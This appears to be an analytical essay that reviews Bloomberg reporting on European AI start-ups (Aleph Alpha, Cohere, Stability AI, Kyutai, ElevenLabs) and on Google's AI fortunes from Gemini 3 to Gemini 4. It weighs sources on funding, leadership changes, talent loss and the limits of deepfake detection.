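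Mukherjee and Ersen (2026) reported for Reuters that Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and governments, agreed in April 2026 to buy Aleph Alpha. The Schwarz Group promised to invest $600 million in Cohere. BetaKit's *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (2026) reported that the two AI companies signed their agreement in September and expected to complete the purchase by the end of the year if regulators approved.

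The companies call the deal a merger, but it is a takeover in practice, according to the German news agency dpa in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026). Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, predicted that it would create a "global AI champion". The combined company will have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin and keep Heidelberg as a research centre. In October Cohere announced the first stage of a funding round in which it hoped to raise up to 7 billion Canadian dollars, at a valuation of about €24 billion. The research firm Sacra noted that Cohere did not disclose how much it had raised so far.

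Bergen's account of Aleph Alpha's retreat has held up well, including the detail that the company would keep developing models. Around the start of October 2026, the company released a model called Kolibri for public administration and industry, according to dpa-AFX's *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

### Investor pressure at Stability AI

Aleph Alpha's investors may have discussed replacing its chief executive. One of the largest investors in London-based Stability AI demanded in writing that the company replace its chief executive. Investors valued Stability AI, which made the popular image generator Stable Diffusion, at $1 billion in 2022. In March 2023 Katie Roof, Bergen and Hannah Miller reported that it was trying to raise money at a $4 billion valuation. Fortune reprinted their article.

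By that autumn Stability was in trouble. Bergen and Metz reported in *Fresh off an Intel investment, Stability AI looks for buyers* (2023) that the investment firm Coatue had called on the chief executive, Emad Mostaque, to step down. In a letter, Coatue blamed his leadership for senior managers leaving and the company's weak finances, and asked for details of executives' pay. Bergen and Metz learned of the letter's contents from people familiar with the matter and do not say that they saw it.

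Two people said that Stability was spending about $8 million a month in October, when Intel invested just under $50 million. If Stability had no revenue, Intel's money would have lasted about six months. Mostaque wrote on X that revenue had been $1.2 million in August and would reach $3 million in November, then deleted the post. Revenue of $3 million would have covered less than 40% of the monthly spending.

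Two people said Intel's money also had conditions, including that Stability use Intel processors. Stability denied that the money it had received depended on using any specific hardware. If the two people were right, Andrulis had good reason to be wary of investors who also sell computing.

Several people said Stability had approached possible buyers. One said these included Cohere, which reportedly refused to talk. A Stability spokesperson replied that the company was not trying to sell itself and that Mostaque's leadership had been "instrumental" to its success. Mostaque resigned four months later. Metz and Bergen (2024), in *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny*, reported that more members of the senior staff had left in the meantime. Mostaque said resigning was his own decision and that he wanted to work on the concentration of power in AI.

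His resignation supports the reporting on investor pressure but does not prove that Coatue forced him out. Stability later found a new chief executive and new investors, including former Facebook president Sean Parker, according to ABC News' *AI image-generator startup Stability AI looks for reshoot with new CEO*.

Both articles also mention that people had used AI image tools to make convincing fake pictures, including one of Donald Trump running from FBI agents. Coatue was the most forceful outside check on the company, but its reported complaints in the dispute with Mostaque were about finances and management, not such misuse.

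### Safety beside independence and compliance

The start-ups mostly promised protections for their customers. Aleph Alpha's "European values" were about openness, independence and obeying the law, and Ensthaler thought the company was well placed to meet German data privacy rules. Its language had changed little by 2026, when co-chief executive Ilhan Scheer promised "sovereignty, transparency and regulatory compliance" in Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse*. Cohere (2026) advertised governance safeguards "tied to digital sovereignty".

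Mistral defined sovereignty as control over data, models, computing and the systems a customer puts into use. A hospital or ministry has good reason to want that control, and being able to audit a system may help it find faults. But control over a model does not stop the customer from using it to harm others.

Bergen's Aleph Alpha article does not discuss what harm the company's models might do. The Mistral profile touches on the subject once, when it lists the EU's broad AI law among the difficulties facing European companies. This is weak evidence about the companies, which may have done safety work that business reporters did not ask about, but it shows that the subject rarely came up when founders and investors explained what would make a European AI company succeed.

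Safety received slightly more attention at Kyutai, a non-profit laboratory in Paris. Niel and other backers, including the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt, launched it in November 2023 with €300 million. The funding shows that a European AI non-profit could attract substantial backing, although Niel had related commercial interests. He was also paying for a supercomputer at his cloud company, Scaleway, according to French Tech Journal.

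Bergen (2024), in *French billionaire Xavier Niel is building a ChatGPT competitor*, reported on the launch of Kyutai's voice assistant, Moshi, that July. OpenAI had demonstrated a similar product in May, then delayed it over safety concerns. Kyutai presented Moshi as the first real-time voice assistant to reach the public and planned to release the model and research openly. Its chief science officer, Hervé Jégou, addressed safety "briefly", saying that the lab would identify and track audio from its AI using indexing and watermarks, which are hidden signals that software can detect. But people who run an open model on their own computers may be able to switch the watermarking off. Kyutai still wanted to be first, even though, as a non-profit, it faced no pressure to earn money for shareholders.

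The most detailed reporting on misuse concerns ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company with Polish founders. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice urged them to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs … to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes how Bloomberg tested the company's main tool for recognising its own audio.

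Bloomberg obtained the recording from the state's attorney general and ran it through the tool, which gave a 2% likelihood that it was synthetic or came from ElevenLabs. Pindrop, a firm that detects voice fraud, then removed background noise and silence and cut the audio into 155 quarter-second segments. It compared them with samples from more than 100 speech systems and concluded that the recording almost certainly came from ElevenLabs. When Bloomberg ran Pindrop's cleaned version through the same tool, it showed an 84% match.

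Pindrop's founder explained that a recording of a phone call loses information the tool needs. A moderator on ElevenLabs' support channel said the tool worked only on the original file. Victims of a fake call have only the phone recording, so the safeguard was least reliable for the people who most needed it. The reporters tested the tool themselves and an outside firm helped explain the result, which makes this stronger evidence than a company's description of its own precautions.

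ElevenLabs suspended the account behind the recording, according to one person familiar with the matter. The company would not comment on specific incidents but said it took misuse extremely seriously. Its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, had told Bloomberg the week before that five of its 40 staff worked on content moderation and that 99% of uses were positive. The company had generated more than 100 years of audio in the previous twelve months, so if his percentage applied to the length of the audio, the other 1% would be more than a year.

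ElevenLabs could at least suspend the account, because customers used its service online and paid for voice cloning by credit card. Stability and Kyutai chose to release models that people could run themselves, so the developer has no account to suspend.

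## Reporting on Google's AI strategy and what happened next

For three years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, analysts, a Google engineer and the company's former chief executive said that Google had fallen behind in AI. Bergen and his Bloomberg colleague Newley Purnell wrote in *Google, the sleeping giant in global AI race, now ‘fully awake’* (2025) that this was no longer true. The headline came from Neil Shah, an analyst at Counterpoint Research. The reporters relied on published figures, company statements and outside experts. They quoted no anonymous Google employees, so the article describes how the company looked from outside.

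### Why Google looked strong in November 2025

Google had just released Gemini 3, the latest version of its main large language model. It topped LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes, and Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "clearly a tier 1 LLM".

Google also had its own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). It first designed them more than a decade earlier to speed up search, and for years it was effectively their only customer. In October 2025 Anthropic said it would use as many as a million of them, in a deal worth tens of billions of dollars. The deal is better evidence of the chips' quality than Google's own claims, because Anthropic's business depends on the models it runs on them. The Information, a technology news site, then reported that Meta planned to use TPUs from 2027. Google would not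 discuss those plans, and Meta declined to comment.

Google made the chips, the cloud service, the models and the apps, and it had data from its search index, Android phones and YouTube. Bergen and Purnell wrote that "in theory" this gave Google more control than OpenAI had and let it pay suppliers less. Google's cloud business took in $15.2 billion in the third quarter, 34% more than a year earlier.

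They also reported several reasons for doubt. Google's cloud business was still third, behind Amazon's and Microsoft's. Google said its Gemini app had 650 million users, while OpenAI said ChatGPT had 800 million every week. ChatGPT's app had 93 million monthly downloads, compared with Gemini's 73 million. Shah said businesses were adopting Google's AI more slowly than Microsoft's or Anthropic's. Meryem Arik, who runs the AI start-up Doubleword, said customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud, and that the chips mainly suited a few companies with very large computing bills.

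### What the share price measured

Alphabet's market value had risen by almost $1 trillion since mid-October. Warren Buffett had taken a $4.9 billion stake, and the report about Meta pushed the shares up further. These facts show that investors expected Google to make more money, not that its models were better. Google had also recently avoided a break-up in an American antitrust case, which made the company safer to own without improving Gemini.

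Two versions of the article show how quickly the market evidence changed. In the one Fortune reprinted, Nvidia's shares had fallen by as much as 5.51% that day, erasing $243 billion in market value, as investors considered competition from Google's chips. Advisor Perspectives, a site for financial advisers, carried a later version with closing prices. Nvidia had recovered more than half of the loss within hours and ended the day down 2.6%, or $115 billion.

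### Pichai's plans before ChatGPT

Four years earlier, after Alphabet had briefly passed $2 trillion in value, Emily Chang of Bloomberg Television asked Pichai where the next trillion would come from. Bergen (2021) wrote up the interview in *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says the company’s next $1 trillion will come*. Pichai chose internet search, Google's oldest product, and expected people to ask computers more questions by voice and through "multimodal experiences", which combine forms such as speech, text and images. He described AI as "underlying" Google's growth businesses: cloud computing, YouTube and the app store.

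In 2021, AI was a way for Google to improve its existing products. Bergen compared Google with Microsoft and Facebook, which were promoting the metaverse, and no company in the article threatened search. By 2025, he and Purnell were describing ChatGPT as the first real threat to search in years, and Google was selling AI models and chips as products. Pichai was right that search would have to adapt, but he did not foresee, at least in that interview, that a chatbot would force the change.

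The 2021 article also covers staff dissent in more detail. Three years after staff protests led Google to shelve its Chinese search engine, Pichai still did not expect to bring most of its services to China. The only mention of safety in either article is his view that the United States and China could work together on AI safety.

### Hassabis in Bergen's articles

Fortune's archive lists 30 articles that Bergen wrote, alone or with colleagues, from June 2021 to December 2025. None is an interview with Hassabis. Bergen and Purnell described him without quoting him. They wrote that DeepMind's work in areas such as protein folding had won a Nobel prize and suggested new commercial strategies, but had added little to Google's profits. They also wrote that since the 2023 merger the lab had focused "almost squarely" on general-purpose models that could keep up with those of OpenAI and others.

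Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026), by Bergen and Amy Thomson, opens with several executives' comments, including Hassabis's remark at the World Economic Forum in January that China's technology was only months behind America's. In 2021, Pichai had called Google "neck to neck" with Chinese companies. Both men were discussing competition between countries, and Bergen's confirmed articles do not directly describe how Hassabis weighed research and products against safety.

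In January 2024, Bergen and three colleagues reported that DeepMind scientists were talking to investors about founding a start-up in Paris and might raise more than €200 million, according to *Mark Bergen Bloomberg*, the Indian broadcaster NDTV's list of his articles. The 2025 article nevertheless credited Hassabis with helping to keep key engineers despite offers worth millions of dollars, a claim that soon looked much weaker.

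### The model that never came out

In May 2026 Google presented Gemini 3.5 Pro, its next major model, and promised to release it in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July, and never released the model.

The explanations depend on what employees told reporters. The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* says ten current and former employees told Bloomberg in July that the model had missed internal goals for writing code. Google had changed its training data, with disappointing results, and its cloud, Android and DeepMind teams were all building coding tools. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) had described similar worries in April. Bergen's involvement in either story is unconfirmed.

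One DeepMind engineer told Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the trouble began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Rivals were meanwhile improving at coding and at agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. If the engineer is right, the weakness already existed in November, when Gemini 3 was winning praise for its coding. Outside analysts could hardly have known about Google's decision to focus on search and chat, although Shah's remark about business customers was a useful hint. Google acknowledged to Nolan that it needed to improve at both coding and agents.

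Google had its own chips, but not enough of them. Two people told Reuters that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding with fewer resources, according to CTech's *Sergey Brin is pushing Google to go all in on Gemini*. Google would not comment, but Pichai had told financial analysts that the company was expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs. Bergen and Purnell had rightly treated Anthropic's chip order as a sign of Google's strength, but the order also helped supply a competitor whose models overtook Google's. No evidence shows that it took chips away from Gemini.

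Employees agreed more about their exhaustion than about its effects. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026), half a dozen current and former staff said poor morale was contributing to the delays. Nolan's four sources instead emphasised that having to catch up for the second time in less than five years had damaged morale. Both may be true. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that people burned out under constant pressure. Google replied that AI was intensely competitive and pointed to researchers who had publicly expressed excitement about their work. The same anonymous employee may have spoken to several reporters, so there may be fewer separate sources than the combined number of interviews suggests.

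### Departures from the lab

In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI. Within a day, John Jumper left for Anthropic. Jumper had shared the Nobel prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues followed him. Earlier in the year Google had moved Jumper to a team working on AI coding, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

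Zeki Data, a British data company, used public information to measure the wider trend. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, and that by the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two. The lab was still growing, and the two figures do not show how much of the decline came after Bergen and Purnell's article. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of such hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26, with Mistral and Anthropic gaining the most.

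People left DeepMind for several reasons. Rivals offered more cash, and shares in OpenAI or Anthropic could become very valuable once those companies went public. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned over the Pentagon contract. Some researchers also disliked the lab's shift from research to products. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

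In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had also made publishing harder, with a stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically important papers. Researchers found it particularly difficult to publish work that might expose weaknesses in a product, which is the kind of work Gebru's team had wanted to protect. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Bergen and Purnell did not mention these rules when they wrote about Google's recovery, although the rules were already public.

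### Who was running Gemini

Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab on 5 August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice-president reporting to Pichai, without the title of chief executive. On the same day Jeff Dean, by then DeepMind's chief scientist, and three senior colleagues left to found a start-up. Google insisted the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), and Alphabet's shares fell 4%.

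Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, where Kavukcuoglu works. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep its separate leadership and its freedom to choose research. But two people told Reuters that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at a staff meeting the next day that several non-technical teams would move into Google's corporate structure. Moving those teams reduces the lab's independence, but it does not show that Google had taken control of the research.

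The change at the top may have mattered less than it seemed. Peers argued in *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that Kavukcuoglu already ran the lab day to day, and five people told Reuters that he had taken charge of model development more than a year earlier. Hassabis came close to confirming this in his joint announcement with Pichai, where he told staff that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his fellow leaders, "as they have been for a while".

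If so, Kavukcuoglu was in charge of model development when Google released Gemini 3. Bergen and Purnell correctly named Hassabis as the head of the combined AI effort but did not mention Kavukcuoglu, so their article gave readers little idea of who was making the decisions about Gemini.

### Gemini 4 and the verdict of 2025

Google announced its next flagship model, Argon, on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). At first only a small group of trusted cybersecurity specialists could use it. The company reported that Argon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on several benchmarks (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). The same day, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees who had tested the model found its performance disappointing. Google called that inaccurate. On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced that developers, businesses, scientists and consumers were getting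 access.

Mills suggested that Google's slowness might look better in light of the public debate about AI safety. But the reported reasons for Gemini 3.5 Pro's delay were poor coding, internal rivalry and low morale, so caution doesn't seem to explain it. Argon's release is better evidence of care. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release, and it restricted access for 13 days, saying it would do more testing before widening it.

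The argument about Google's resources has held up well. The Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to more than 950 million by August 2026, according to Google. That month, Google's best model ranked behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, according to Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the testing firm Artificial Analysis. He still thought Google could do very well, because its chips, cloud and apps would support it while its models lagged. By October, Google was again competing with the leading developers.

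The phrase "fully awake" did not describe the months in between well. Gemini 3's test results were real, but they measured only one model at one point in time, and Hill-Smith said Google had held first place only "for a brief moment". Reporters had to talk to the staff to find out whether the next model was on schedule or whether its engineers were exhausted, because investors' confidence could not show either.
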